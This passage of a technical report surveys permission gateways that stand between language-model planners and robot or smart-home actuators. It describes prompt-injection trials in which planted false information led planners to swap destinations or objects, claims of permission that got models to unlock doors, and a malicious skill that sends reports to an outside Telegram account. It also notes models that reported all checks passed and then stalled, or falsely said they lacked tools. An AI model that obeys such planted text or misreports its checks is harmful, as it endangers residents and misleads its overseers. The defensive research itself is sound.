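To belong to the set, an action has to pass every check: robot, action type, object, region, limits, time, state and source. A *trace* is a complete run, written as s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, aₙ, sₙ, where each action takes the robot from one state to the next. The trace is authorised when

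aᵢ ∈ Π_M(sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

The index i − 1 means the gateway checks each action against the state just before it. Handing over the package is therefore outside the permitted set at the pharmacy, inside it at Station 101, and can be outside it again once the nurse has the package. The definition limits what the robot does but doesn't require it to act, so a robot that sits at the pharmacy all day also has an authorised trace.

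### Which source may set which field

A *provenance label* records where a value entered the system. AuthGuard-R has eight: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model. For each field f, the set AllowedSrc(f) lists the labels whose values may set it. Normally, only an operator or supervisor may set the destination, the object or the permission to record, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text in camera images, overheard speech and the planner's output may describe the world or suggest an action but may not change a mission field.

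A label does not show whether a value is true. Each field has its own label because a single prompt may mix a signed mission with text from a poster. In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, the surrounding software assigned the labels, since a planner misled by an attacker might report the wrong source.

The labels add little in the case of the notice about Station 103, because that station is not among the signed regions and the request fails anyway. They matter more when a permission depends on circumstances. Suppose a mission lets the robot return to base if its battery is low. A reading from the trusted battery sensor should satisfy that condition, but a printed note that the battery is low should not. Chepuri and Srivastava came across this case by accident. In an early run, their mission allowed the return but omitted the battery condition, so the gateway admitted the action. When they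 added the condition and replayed the action, the gateway refused it.

The battery case shows the main limit of a signature, which proves only that the holder of a key approved this exact record. It does not prove that the record is sensible, complete or safe, or that it matches the physical world. An operator with a valid key can sign a harmful mission. If the robot's position estimate is Station 101 but the robot is at Station 103, every check can pass even though the robot is in the wrong place. The checks can also pass wrongly if the translator gives two different tool calls the same standard name.

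A signature also remains valid after the job is over. To stop somebody from running yesterday's delivery again, the gateway must keep a lasting record of finished missions. If the gateway crashes and an older copy of that record is restored, the old mission could be run again. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gateway, but the proof assumes that the gateway evaluates the mission correctly and has correct information about the robot's state.

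### Who can write the rules

Few homeowners will write conditions such as "lease.grantee eq_field envelope.sender_id", so Zhan and colleagues had language models write them before deployment, when no untrusted message could interfere. They used four open models, two of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of six configurations. Each configuration received the required format, a list of valid field names, and English rules for five actions: unlocking each of three doors, silencing a siren, and stopping a camera from recording.

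A program then checked that each draft was well formed, that it kept the four lease guards and added at least one condition on the state of the home, and that it admitted a sample request the policy should allow. Of 30 drafts, 28 passed on the first try. The other two, both from Llama 3.3 70B, left out a lease guard, and the model corrected them when given the error message. All 30 final policies were equivalent to ones the researchers had prepared. Even Mistral Small 24B, which was a poor gatekeeper in the same study, got all five of its policies right on the first try.

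This is good evidence that models can translate clear rules into a small language, but the three tests would not catch every bad translation. A draft that kept the lease guards and the presence source but dropped the 30-second limit would pass all three. The researchers could rule out such omissions by comparing drafts with reference policies, which an owner who asks a model to write the policy usually doesn't have.

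Ordinary policy documents are also less orderly than the rules in that experiment. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used 714 sentences from four public datasets. Their model fills in a fixed template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A conventional program then turns the template into a policy. The rules matched the meaning of the text for 95.7% of the sentences and had errors for the other 31.

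Checks on form miss most errors of this kind. In one of their examples, a sentence that lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier is translated into a well-formed rule that opens the whole record. In an earlier system by the same group, five structural tests caught only 9.2% of the errors the researchers planted. The newer system therefore translates each rule back into English and has a model compare it with the original sentence. This sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. Because it missed the other five, a person should read every rule for an irreversible skill, whether or not the system flags it.

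Part of the difficulty is interpreting the prose. Two people who classified the sentences independently did not always agree on what type of rule a sentence contained. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system for translating prose into the policy language Rego. It also identifies interpreting and validating the text as the main difficulty, and writing the code as a lesser one.

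### Permissions from a skill's own description

The written instructions that usually come with agent skills look like a ready source of rules because they describe which tools and files each step uses. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses such instructions to train a model that assigns work to other agents and decides what each may access. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, generated tasks and step-by-step procedures from the skills and carried them out. The training set consists of the 2,871 runs that passed a separate review by the same model. After training, the tool permissions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B granted rose in precision from 59.9% to 73.3%, and the file permissions from 35.4% to 59.5%. It also completed 56.6% of tasks, up from 45.0%.

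Precision here reflects how much of the access the model granted was necessary, so the model was still granting a good deal of unnecessary access. These were software tasks, where an unnecessary file permission may do no harm. At this level of precision, the method could draft an authority table for a robot but could not replace the person who approves it.

A deeper objection is that the text of a skill does not determine what a particular request permits. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a skill that tracks working hours and draws a chart of them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Permissions copied from those instructions would approve all of this. Wu and colleagues instead judge each action a against the user's request p:

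excessive(a, p) = sensitive(a) and (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)).

An action counts as excessive if the user still gets what they asked for when the skill is run again without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 public skills contained at least one excessive action.

This test would need care on a robot, because a precaution often looks unnecessary in a run where nothing goes wrong. If Mobipick drove across an empty room with its arm out and still completed its errand, the test would count retracting the arm as unnecessary. The first half of the definition is easier to apply to a robot, since it depends only on whether the request covers the action.

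### Expressive rules and readable rules

Edge Skillguard's policy fits on a few lines because its language leaves a lot out. The language has no "less than" operator, so it cannot directly express the hospital robot's limit of 0.8 metres per second. It has no way to count, so it cannot express "once" either. It also cannot check that a badge belongs to a nurse on duty, because *includes* searches a list for a fixed value and cannot take that value from the badge reader. A designer can work around these limits by having a trusted program do the check and store the result in a field, such as "badge_on_duty", for the policy to test. This keeps the policy short, but puts part of the rule in a program that someone reading the policy may never see.

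A rule's meaning can also change if the policy language is too weak to express it. Habib and colleagues export their policies to a format that cannot express conditions, so the conditions become comments, which the enforcing program ignores. For example, "the robot may open the compartment when stationary" would become "the robot may open the compartment". They also tested a stricter export that drops every conditional permission, which is safer but blocks legitimate requests.

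Temporal logic is much more expressive. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes it as the standard mathematical language for sequences, prohibitions and obligations. A rule for the hospital robot might be

always (loaded → (locked until at_station_101)),

meaning that whenever the robot carries the package, its compartment stays locked until it reaches Station 101. In the standard definition, however, "until" also requires the robot to get there eventually. A robot that takes an undelivered package back to Desk A, with the compartment locked throughout, breaks the rule. A weaker form of "until" removes the requirement, but the English sentence gives no hint of which form the author chose. Checking such formulas can also take a great deal of computation in the worst case.

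*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists ways to avoid writing the formulas by hand: structured English, graphical editors, translation by language models, and learning from examples of good behaviour. These make rules easier to produce, but somebody still has to judge whether the result is right, and people seem to be bad at this.

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann gave 62 people formal rules for the players in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or ruled out every plan. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants did well on rules that guaranteed a win but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident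 when wrong as when right. Failing to notice that a rule allows a bad outcome is the worse error for an authority table, because the reviewer then approves a rule that permits actions it should block.

The game was harder than most reviews of a door policy would be, since participants had to foresee every plan that the rules allowed, and most had little training in formal methods. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether a householder can understand their seven conditions. Short, flat rules are plausibly easier to check than temporal formulas, but Siu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume so.

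In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules for software agents from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for any situation in which the rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators confirm the final rules, which stay fixed while the agent is running. The solver covers every situation the system can describe, but it can only test requirements that somebody has written down.

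ActGov's richer vocabulary also makes the decision depend on a language model again, because some of its fields, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text, can't be measured directly and a model has to fill them in while the agent runs. The rules also transferred poorly to different tasks. On one set of tasks, an agent completed 77% without any rules, 60% with rules developed on similar tasks, and 10% with rules developed on a different set. No attacks succeeded under the transferred rules, but only because those rules blocked nearly everything. A similar problem is likely when a designer moves a policy from one hospital to another.

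An owner can also review a small policy by looking at its decisions instead of its wording. Zhan and colleagues ran the front-door policy on 378,000 combinations of good and bad values in a few seconds, and it allowed 54 of them. An owner could read those 54 and decide whether the door should open in each case. The list would also expose the fault in D1, provided that the test values included "Lockdown" with a capital letter.

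## Placing the check between the model and the actuators

A designer can put a rule in the planner's prompt, give it to a second language model that reviews each call, build it into the gateway, or enforce it lower down, in the robot's message system and motor controllers. In the first two cases, a language model reads the rule together with the request, so the wording of the request can affect the decision.

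Some earlier robot systems put their rules in the prompt. In *AutoRT* (2024), a large model proposes tasks for a group of robots based on what is in front of them, so that they can collect training data. The model is prompted with a "robot constitution", a set of rules in prose, and proposals are critiqued against the same rules. This suits a system that generates its own tasks, because nobody can list those tasks in advance. But it leaves the model to interpret the rules, and a planner may ignore a rule in its prompt, as Mobipick sometimes did.

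### The same door under different checks

Zhan and colleagues compared the prompt, a model checker and the gateway, using the front-door policy with seven conditions. A language model acted as the agent in charge of the locks. It received a request from another agent and could read the state of the home, unlock a door or decline. The researchers used the same six configurations as in their test of rule-writing: Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, each with and without reasoning, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B.

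They prepared 60 states of the home in which the policy permits unlocking and 60 in which it does not. Each state in the second group had one fault: an old presence reading, a missing or unaccepted source for that reading, a lease that belonged to another agent, a lease for a different version of the home's state, or a lease that did not cover the front door. They tested each configuration twice on every faulty state, once with only an order to unlock and once with an added claim that permission or evidence existed, and once on every good state.

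The researchers repeated these 180 episodes under four conditions. In one, the model had no rule. In another, it had a one-sentence instruction to confirm that the resident was home. In a third, it had the whole policy in prose, an instruction to read the state first, and a warning that a claim in a message does not replace the checks. In the last, a separate model received the policy, the state and the request, and answered "allow" or "deny". This came to 4,320 episodes. The study included 9,510 episodes in all, and most of the others repeated the last two conditions with some randomness in the models' output.

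| Check | Unauthorised unlocks | Range across configurations | False denials | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 46–100% | 1% | 0–5% |
| One-line rule | 91% | 83–100% | 4% | 0–7% |
| Full policy in the prompt | 25% | 7–88% | 17% | 0–72% |
| Separate model as checker | 18% | 3–48% | 9% | 0–40% |
| Gateway with typed conditions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 87% is less surprising than it looks because those models had not been told about leases or presence, so they broke no instruction by unlocking the door on request. The one-line rule also covered only part of the policy. In 36 of the 60 faulty states, the resident was at home and the fault was in the lease, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would still have unlocked the door 60% of the time. Still, the actual rate of 91% shows that the rule had little effect.

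The full policy is a fairer test of a prompt. The models made 183 unauthorised unlocks under it, and in 177 of these they had read the state of the home, including the faulty value, before calling the unlock tool. Mistral unlocked the door in 106 of 120 episodes.

Llama made far fewer unauthorised unlocks, 12, but it also completed only 17 of the 60 legitimate requests. It often reported that every check had passed and then stopped without calling the tool. When the researchers added randomness to its output, its rate of unauthorised unlocks on requests with a claim rose from 15% to 61%, while its false denials fell from 72% to 24%. Its initially low rate of unauthorised unlocks had come from stalling, and there was little sign that it was checking the policy. Llama and Mistral each gave different verdicts across runs on 26 of the 60 faulty states.

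The separate checker did better on average, and its best configuration, Gemma with reasoning, allowed 3 of 120 unauthorised requests and refused no legitimate ones. Without reasoning, Gemma allowed 5 unauthorised requests and refused 24 of the 60 legitimate ones. A designer who uses a model as a checker therefore has to test the exact configuration that will run.

### Near misses and claims of permission

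Many of the errors involved values that were nearly right. With the full policy in the prompt, the models accepted 69% of values that differed from a valid one only in capitalization, and 50% of those with an extra space or character. They accepted 43% of wildcards, partial names and values of the wrong type, and 33% of readings that were one or two seconds too old. They accepted 14% of clearly different values, mostly because of Mistral. Gemma and Qwen accepted none of these, with or without reasoning.

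The overall 25% therefore depends on the mix of faults in the test. The values were clearly different in 72 of every 120 faulty episodes, and a test with more near misses would probably have given a higher rate.

How much a near miss matters depends on the field. Few householders would mind if the door opened on a reading 31 seconds old when the limit is 30. Accepting "guest_phone" as the resident's phone is more serious, as is accepting a lease that says "unlock" without naming a door, which could turn permission for one door into permission for all of them. The models accepted errors of both kinds.

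Claims of permission had their largest effect on Mistral when it had no rule. It unlocked the door in 2 of 60 episodes when the order came without a claim and in 53 of 60 when it came with one. It read the state of the home in all 60 episodes without a claim, but in only 10 of those with one. In the 58 episodes without a claim where it did not unlock the door, it read the state and then reported that it lacked the tools to continue, so its behaviour was not quite caution.

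The claims made less difference in the other tests. With no rule, the other five configurations unlocked the door in 291 of 300 episodes without a claim and 281 with one. Across all six configurations, adding a claim raised the number of unlocks from 88 to 95 out of 360 under the full policy and lowered it from 66 to 62 with the model checker. An unsupported claim seems to matter most when a model's decision could go either way and it has no detailed policy to apply. The gateway never reads the message, so a claim cannot affect its decision.

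### What the gateway's result means

The gateway refused all 5,550 faulty requests in the study and admitted all 3,960 good ones. This is partly true by definition, because the gateway applies the same policy that determines which requests are faulty. The result shows that the gateway applied the seven conditions correctly and that its decisions did not vary with the model, the prompt or chance, but not that these are the right conditions for a front door.

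Zhan and colleagues also tested the gateway on a live message broker, the program that carries messages between the agents. They generated 682 violations of their five household policies and 150 permitted requests, and the gateway again made no errors.

The check is also fast. On a small four-core computer, checking the seven conditions took about 14 microseconds. A complete decision through the broker took a median of 0.98 milliseconds, compared with 0.54 milliseconds for passing the message on unchecked, and 99% of decisions took no more than 1.45 milliseconds. Most of the added time was spent reading the state of the home. With the full policy in the prompt, the models' median times ranged from 0.42 to 5.37 seconds on a large graphics processor. Those times cover the whole exchange, including the call to the unlock tool, so they somewhat overstate how long the models take to check the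 policy. A half-second delay hardly matters for a front door, but it would matter for a machine that needs a decision before each short movement.

None of these tests moved a lock, because the models' tools were stubs, which record a call without acting on it, and the live requests went only as far as a test inbox. The models ran locally in a compressed form that uses about four bits for each stored number. As Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, proprietary models, other prompts or further training might give different rates. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the largest models of 2026 would behave. Larger models may well compare values more carefully, but a requester can still try to influence any model that reads the message.

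### Planners that follow planted instructions

Chepuri and Srivastava tested AuthGuard-R against attacks on the planner. In each trial, the planner received a task along with false information meant to make it depart from the mission, for example by choosing another destination or object. They ran ten trials for each combination of six kinds of change, two planners and two ways of producing the attacks, for a total of 240.

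| Planner | Fixed attacks that changed the planner's action | Attacks revised after each reply | Refused by the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | All 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | All 86 |

The planners proposed 109 actions that violated the mission, and the gateway refused all of them. The gateway's score excludes trials in which a planner ignored the false information.

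The averages combine kinds of change that had very different results. Swapping the object accounted for 17 of Claude's 23 failures. Under the fixed attacks, Qwen followed every attempt in five of the six categories. Neither planner used a capability that the mission had not granted, such as recording video. Revising the attack after each reply made little difference with Claude and weakened the attack with Qwen, perhaps because a second copy of the same small model wrote the revisions.

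As with the front door, the gateway's own rules also determined what counted as a violation. The evaluation is preliminary, as Chepuri and Srivastava say. The actions were symbolic, and no robot or simulator carried them out. In a separate test, the gateway admitted all seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to estimate how often it would refuse legitimate work.

In the trials, the Qwen planner proposed almost four times as many violations as the Claude planner, but none from either got past the gateway. An owner who replaces one planner with another should therefore be able to keep the same permission rules. The owner would still have to retest the translator, because the new planner may express its calls differently.

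### A safety check beside the permission check

Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote eleven unauthorised actions, deliberately choosing ones that broke no physical safety rule. A safety check alone passed all eleven, and adding the permission check stopped them all. Because the actions were selected this way, the test shows that a safety check can miss unauthorised actions, but not how often this matters.

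RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), checks the plans that a language model writes for a robot. A second language model, called the root of trust, is designed to be isolated from hostile user input. It applies general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes the resulting constraints in temporal logic. A conventional program then checks the plan against these constraints and, if the plan breaks one, looks for a safe plan that differs as little as possible from the original. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%.

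A safe trip to Station 103 would normally pass RoboGuard, so the hospital robot also needs a permission check and should move only if the trip passes both.

AuthGuard-R checks permission first, to avoid spending time on the safety of forbidden actions. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that the reverse order also works if both checks must accept. This is true when the safety check can only accept or reject a plan, but RoboGuard can also change the plan. Its nearest safe route to Station 101 might go through a private office, and an earlier permission check would not have covered that route. If a safety check can repair plans, the permission check has to examine the repaired version.

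The same problem can arise in the motor controller. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes control barrier functions, which make small changes to motor commands so that the machine stays within a set of safe states. They still work when the planner has been misled, since they act on the commands. But the controller has no information about whose package the robot is carrying, and a small change that avoids a collision could take the robot outside its permitted region. The gateway can allow for this by leaving a margin at the edges of the region.

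### Making the gateway the only route to the hardware

Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software in which separate programs, called *nodes*, exchange messages on named *topics*. One topic might carry destinations and another wheel speeds. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, explains that by default the messaging system beneath ROS 2 lets any program join without proving its identity. If the planner's program can send wheel speeds straight to the motors, those commands will bypass the gateway.

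SROS2, a toolset Mayoral-Vilches helped develop, can close this route. It gives each *enclave*, a group of programs that share a security identity, a certificate and a signed list of permissions, which other participants check before exchanging messages with it. The ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls* shows how such a list can limit a node to publishing on a single topic. For the hospital robot, the permissions might look like this:

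*Author's illustration*

| Program | May send | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Skill requests | Camera images, map, refusals |
| Gateway | Destinations, door and compartment commands, refusals | Skill requests, robot's position, badge readings |
| Navigation controller | Wheel speeds | Destinations, robot's position |
| Wheel driver | Distance travelled | Wheel speeds |

The planner can now request a trip but cannot start one. In the message layer, SROS2 controls which nodes may send a destination, but it cannot restrict which destination they send, because Station 101 and Station 103 are both destinations on the same topic. The gateway therefore checks whether each destination is allowed.

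A few configuration choices can undo this separation. ROS 2 lets the designer draw an enclave around a process, a user, a whole robot or a swarm. If one enclave covers the whole robot, the planner has the same permissions as the gateway. The same happens when the planner and the gateway run as nodes in one process, since such nodes share an enclave, according to Mayoral-Vilches. Wildcards are also risky because they may cover topics that nobody considered, though they save work when topic names change as robots join and leave.

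SROS2 can draft the permissions from a snapshot of a running robot. The snapshot can miss a brief request to another program, so the first run with the new permissions often blocks something legitimate. The draft can also allow too much. If the planner is sending wheel speeds when SROS2 takes the snapshot, the draft will permit it to continue. Someone needs to compare the draft with the authority table.

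The message layer also has known security weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches reports vulnerabilities in current implementations and unresolved problems in the specification, and doubts that ROS 2 can currently be called secure. As an interim measure, he recommends encrypting the traffic by sending it through a virtual private network. This helps against outsiders but does little to protect against a misled planner already inside the network.

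Edge Skillguard gives each agent its own message channel. The gateway identifies the sender by the channel, regardless of the name in the message. In tests, the gateway rejected a message that falsely named the root agent as its sender, and the broker blocked four attempts by an agent to publish outside its own channel.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the gateway stops working. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a controller must not start accepting the planner's raw commands when the gateway crashes. They suggest a small, separately authorised set of emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous force. A simple test is to switch off the gateway and have the planner request a short, harmless movement. If the robot moves, there is another route to the motors. The maker's phone app, the remote control and the service port should get the same test, since any of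 them may provide a route missing from the software diagram.

### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

Agents often find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to other software. A *server* offers the tools, and the agent's software, the *client*, calls them. The server can attach four labels to each tool.

| Label | What it claims when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
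|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

The default values are cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. But every label is only a hint and may not describe the tool accurately (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

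If a client asks the user to confirm every call except those to read-only tools, a server can remove the confirmation for open_compartment by labeling it read-only. An honest developer could also mislabel Mobipick's *perceive* action as read-only, although it moves the arm. Even correct labels don't describe a call's arguments. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the four labels are enough, and six proposals to change them are open.

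According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions, and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. This affects anyone who limits tools by connection. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a *handle*, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. If a robot's server uses a handle to record an approval, the gateway should check that the handle belongs to the current mission, because the planner could supply one from an earlier mission.

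The labels are still useful for drafting the list of skills, but enforcement has to happen in the program that makes the calls. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) proposes this for software agents. Its system sends calls to local tools, plugins and outside servers through the same permission layer, where the host program authorises what the model proposes. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety. For a robot, a single layer would mean that connecting a new tool server does not add a new set of permission rules.

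### Where a model's judgment helps

Suppose the resident's phone was at the front door five seconds ago, the lease is valid and every other condition holds, but the camera shows a stranger gripping the resident's arm. The gateway will open the door because none of its seven conditions covers this, whereas a model that can see the picture might refuse.

The main argument for keeping a model involved in the decision is that nobody can list every possible harm in advance, and a model can recognise some that the rules omit. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the false information in 97 of the 120 AuthGuard-R trials, although it never saw the signed record that the gateway used.

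Loose matching can help here too. The front-door policy misses "Lockdown" with a capital L, but a model that treats "Phone" as "phone" would probably understand it and refuse. This is untested, because Zhan and colleagues did not include that condition in their comparison of models.

The reply is that a model can contribute this judgment without being able to grant permission. The robot would act only if

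the gateway permits the action, and the safety check accepts it, and the model does not object.

With this arrangement, an attacker who deceives the model cannot get a forbidden action past the gateway. If the model fails to object when it should, the result is the same as if the model had not been there.

A veto can also create problems. When Gemma acted as a checker without reasoning, it refused 40% of legitimate requests, and few residents would tolerate a door that did so. An attacker could also exploit the veto to keep a robot idle. Chepuri and Srivastava cite work in which false but plausible warnings do this. A veto halfway through a movement is not always safe either, as the loaded excavator shows.

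The model should therefore raise its objection before a skill starts, and the robot should refer the question to a person named in the authority table. That person may overrule the model if the objection is mistaken, but this should not change the decision of the gateway or the safety check.

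## Checking a request against sensor readings

A lease permits an agent to ask for the front door to open, but it doesn't record who is at home. To test a gateway that checks only the lease, Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions that require a recent presence reading from an accepted source, then resent the 60 unauthorised requests. The gateway admitted all 12 with an old reading and all 12 with a missing or unaccepted source. It refused the other 36, which had faults in the lease.

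The researchers chose how many requests to put in each group, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a real home. The result still confirms that a valid lease gives no protection when the resident is out.

To make a permission depend on a physical condition, a designer has to define the condition, choose a sensor for it, and set a maximum age for readings. The designer also has to decide how to treat missing or conflicting readings, and how to check afterwards that the action worked.

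### The condition and the sensor

Sensors seldom measure the exact condition a rule depends on. The front-door policy is meant to confirm that the resident is at home, but a phone reading shows only where the phone is. The door button shows only that somebody pressed it. A camera shows a person, and another program has to decide who that person is. None of these readings shows whether the resident wants the door open.

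A rule can fail when the sensor reading used to check a condition doesn't fully establish it, so it helps to write down both the condition and the reading. For example, if the condition is "Robot stationary at Station 101", the wheel sensors can show that the robot has stopped, but not where it is.

The sensor should also be separate from the device it checks. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether devices have done what an agent asked of them. In one example, a heating task with a target of about 80°C, the system accepts that the heater has reached the target only after three consecutive readings between 79 and 81°C from a sensor that is not part of the heater. The readings must be one second apart, and none can be more than 20 seconds old. Taking three readings guards against a momentary spike, and using a separate sensor guards against a heater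 that reports its set temperature instead of its actual one.

### How old a reading may be

The front-door policy accepts a presence reading for 30 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, the resident could be 42 metres away when the door unlocks. A shorter window reduces that distance but makes the gateway refuse more requests while the resident is at home.

*Author's calculation*

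| Freshness window | Distance walked | Refusals if the phone reports every 20 seconds | Refusals among the 60 good requests in the front-door test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.8 m | 90% | 48 |
| 10 seconds | 14 m | 50% | 36 |
| 30 seconds | 42 m | None | None |

The third column is calculated for requests that arrive at random moments, so the latest reading is equally likely to be any age up to 20 seconds. The last column applies each window to the reading ages that Zhan and colleagues used, which ran from 0 to 29 seconds. They picked those ages to cover the window, so a real home would give different numbers. All these refusals are false denials under the 30-second policy. If the owner writes "2 seconds" into the table, they become correct, but the resident still can't get the door open.

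The window has to be longer than the interval between readings and shorter than the time in which the fact could change enough to matter. If the phone reports every 20 seconds and the resident can leave the house in 5, no window meets both conditions, and the designer needs a sensor that reports more often or one that the gateway can poll for a new reading when a request arrives.

An inaccurate clock can also make a freshness window fail. If a camera stamps its own readings and its clock runs 20 seconds fast, a reading 45 seconds old will look 25 seconds old and pass. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the computer that runs the gateway produced the timestamps, so the gateway never compared clocks on two machines. However, stamping a reading when it arrives makes it look newer than it is if it was delayed on the way.

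### Missing and conflicting readings

A missing reading does not show that a condition is false. *OntoAct* (2026), a design for agents that check their proposals against a store of structured knowledge, marks each condition as satisfied, contradicted or unknown. A condition with no reading stays unknown.

For a door lock, "contradicted" and "unknown" both lead to a refusal, but the agent's next step should differ. The agent should drop the request if the camera shows an empty house, and try another sensor or ask somebody if the camera is offline.

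A policy may miss conflicting readings because it has no separate fields for them. The front-door policy tests one source and one time. If the phone places the resident at home while the camera shows an empty hall, the gateway checks only whichever reading is in the store. For the gateway to detect the conflict, the designer has to store each sensor's reading in its own field and add a condition that compares them. When the readings disagree, it seems right to treat the condition as unknown, since the gateway can't tell which sensor is wrong.

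### One command, two effects

A sensor reading can also determine what an action is. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned the work, and a separate program selected which of the model's actions to run.

In one mission, a module inside a power unit has failed and the only spare is unusable. The remaining good modules are in units that are switched on. The rover can harmlessly remove a module from a unit that is off and put it back, but removing one from a unit that is on permanently damages the connector. That removal needs a grant from Earth, which takes 308.5 seconds, mostly for a flight controller's review.

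The planner uses the same *pick* command for swaps and removals. Before each action, the program reads the power state of every unit, so it can distinguish the two. An authority table that listed *pick* as reversible would allow the damage from removals, while listing it as irreversible would add a five-minute wait to every swap.

Huang and colleagues then treat unknown conditions differently for the two kinds of action:

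- A reversible action may run unless a condition is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may run only if every condition is known to be true.

The rover may therefore look for a spare where the inventory lists it, without first verifying the listing. If the slot is empty, the rover loses some time. It must not remove a module from a live unit until the grant arrives.

The researchers compared this mixed rule with two simpler ones. The lenient rule let an action run unless a condition was known to be false, and the strict rule let an action run only if all its conditions were known to be true. They tested each rule in 21,000 simplified trials with correct sensor readings, including trials with deliberately faulty plans and false inventory records. The mixed and strict rules never allowed a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible one with a false condition, while the lenient rule did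 in about 7% of trials.

Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 trials in which the lenient rule had caused a hazard, including some with sensor errors. In almost all of them, the program had acted on an unknown condition as if it were true. It had never obtained a verdict on the false condition in 1,405 trials, and a check had been inconclusive in 616. A false inventory record caused the hazard in the other 12.

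The researchers also ran the rover in a detailed physical simulation with the language model as planner. In 58 runs under the mixed rule, the program received 23 proposals for irreversible actions with at least one unchecked condition. The researchers had inserted four, and the model produced the other 19 during normal work. The program held back all 23. Under the lenient rule, it executed all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. Six put cargo on a stand that was already occupied, and two pulled a module from a live unit.

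A less obvious fault of the strict rule is that refusing every action with a missing reading can prevent the machine from taking that reading. The rover needs an empty gripper to read an item's label, but the rule forbids it to put down what it is holding until it knows that a surface is free. In 319 of the 21,000 trials, the rover ran out of planning attempts without knowing the state of its gripper or what it was holding.

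This is a good argument for leniency about facts such as where a spare is stored, but not about permission. The hospital robot may not drive to Station 103, even though the trip is reversible. If a condition concerns who approved an action, "unknown" should lead to a refusal even if the action can be undone.

On the nine harder missions, the median run took 991 seconds under the mixed rule, compared with 801 under the lenient rule and 1,098 under the strict one. Most checks before an irreversible action were a single label reading, which took 5.7 seconds. If the planner had already picked up the cargo, the check took about eight minutes, because the rover had to put the cargo back, read its label and pick it up again. These times exclude planning, since the researchers stopped the mission clock during each call to the model. Planning added 744 seconds to the median run under the mixed rule.

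The study also suggests an alternative to a freshness window. Huang and colleagues list the facts that can change without the rover, such as power and temperature, and read those before every action. All other facts keep their values until the rover does something that affects them. The hospital robot could treat its package the same way and rely on the label scanned at the pharmacy while the compartment stays locked. But if a technician can open the compartment with a key, its contents can change without the robot, and the designer has to include them among the facts read before every action.

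The mixed rule's guarantee holds only if nothing changes between the sensor reading and the start of the action. This is harder to ensure on an excavator whose joints can drift before dispatch.

### Checking that the action worked

A controller may report "done" when it has only finished its sequence of movements. Huang and colleagues therefore ignore this signal and use physical measurements to judge each skill as "verified", "refuted" or "unverified".

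| Skill | Measurements | When the result is unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Drive or dock | Estimated position within 25 cm of the target for driving and 6 cm for docking, with a limit on the angle | There is no position estimate |
| Press a button | How far the button moved, and whether the arm withdrew | Always, for the equipment's response, which telemetry or a camera settles |
| Pick up | Gripper angle, a lift of at least 5 cm, and movement in the camera image | The image is inconclusive or the item is unknown |
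| Place or hand over | Gripper open, withdrawal of at least 10 cm, and a view of the surface | The surface is out of view or the item is unknown |
| Move the arm to a set posture | Joint sensors | Never, under the written rule |

The rules also exclude the inventory record and any statement the planner generates. If the result is unverified, the program marks the affected fact as unknown, even if it was known before the action.

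The program often reaches no verdict. Only 68% of its judgments about picking up an item were conclusive, 59% of those about pressing a button, and 41% of those about removing a module. But just 0.26% of the conclusive judgments across all skills were wrong. In one run, the rover had completed the task but could not obtain evidence of it, so the program did not report success. For a delivery of medicine, failing to confirm a completed delivery seems better than reporting one that never happened, because somebody can go and check.

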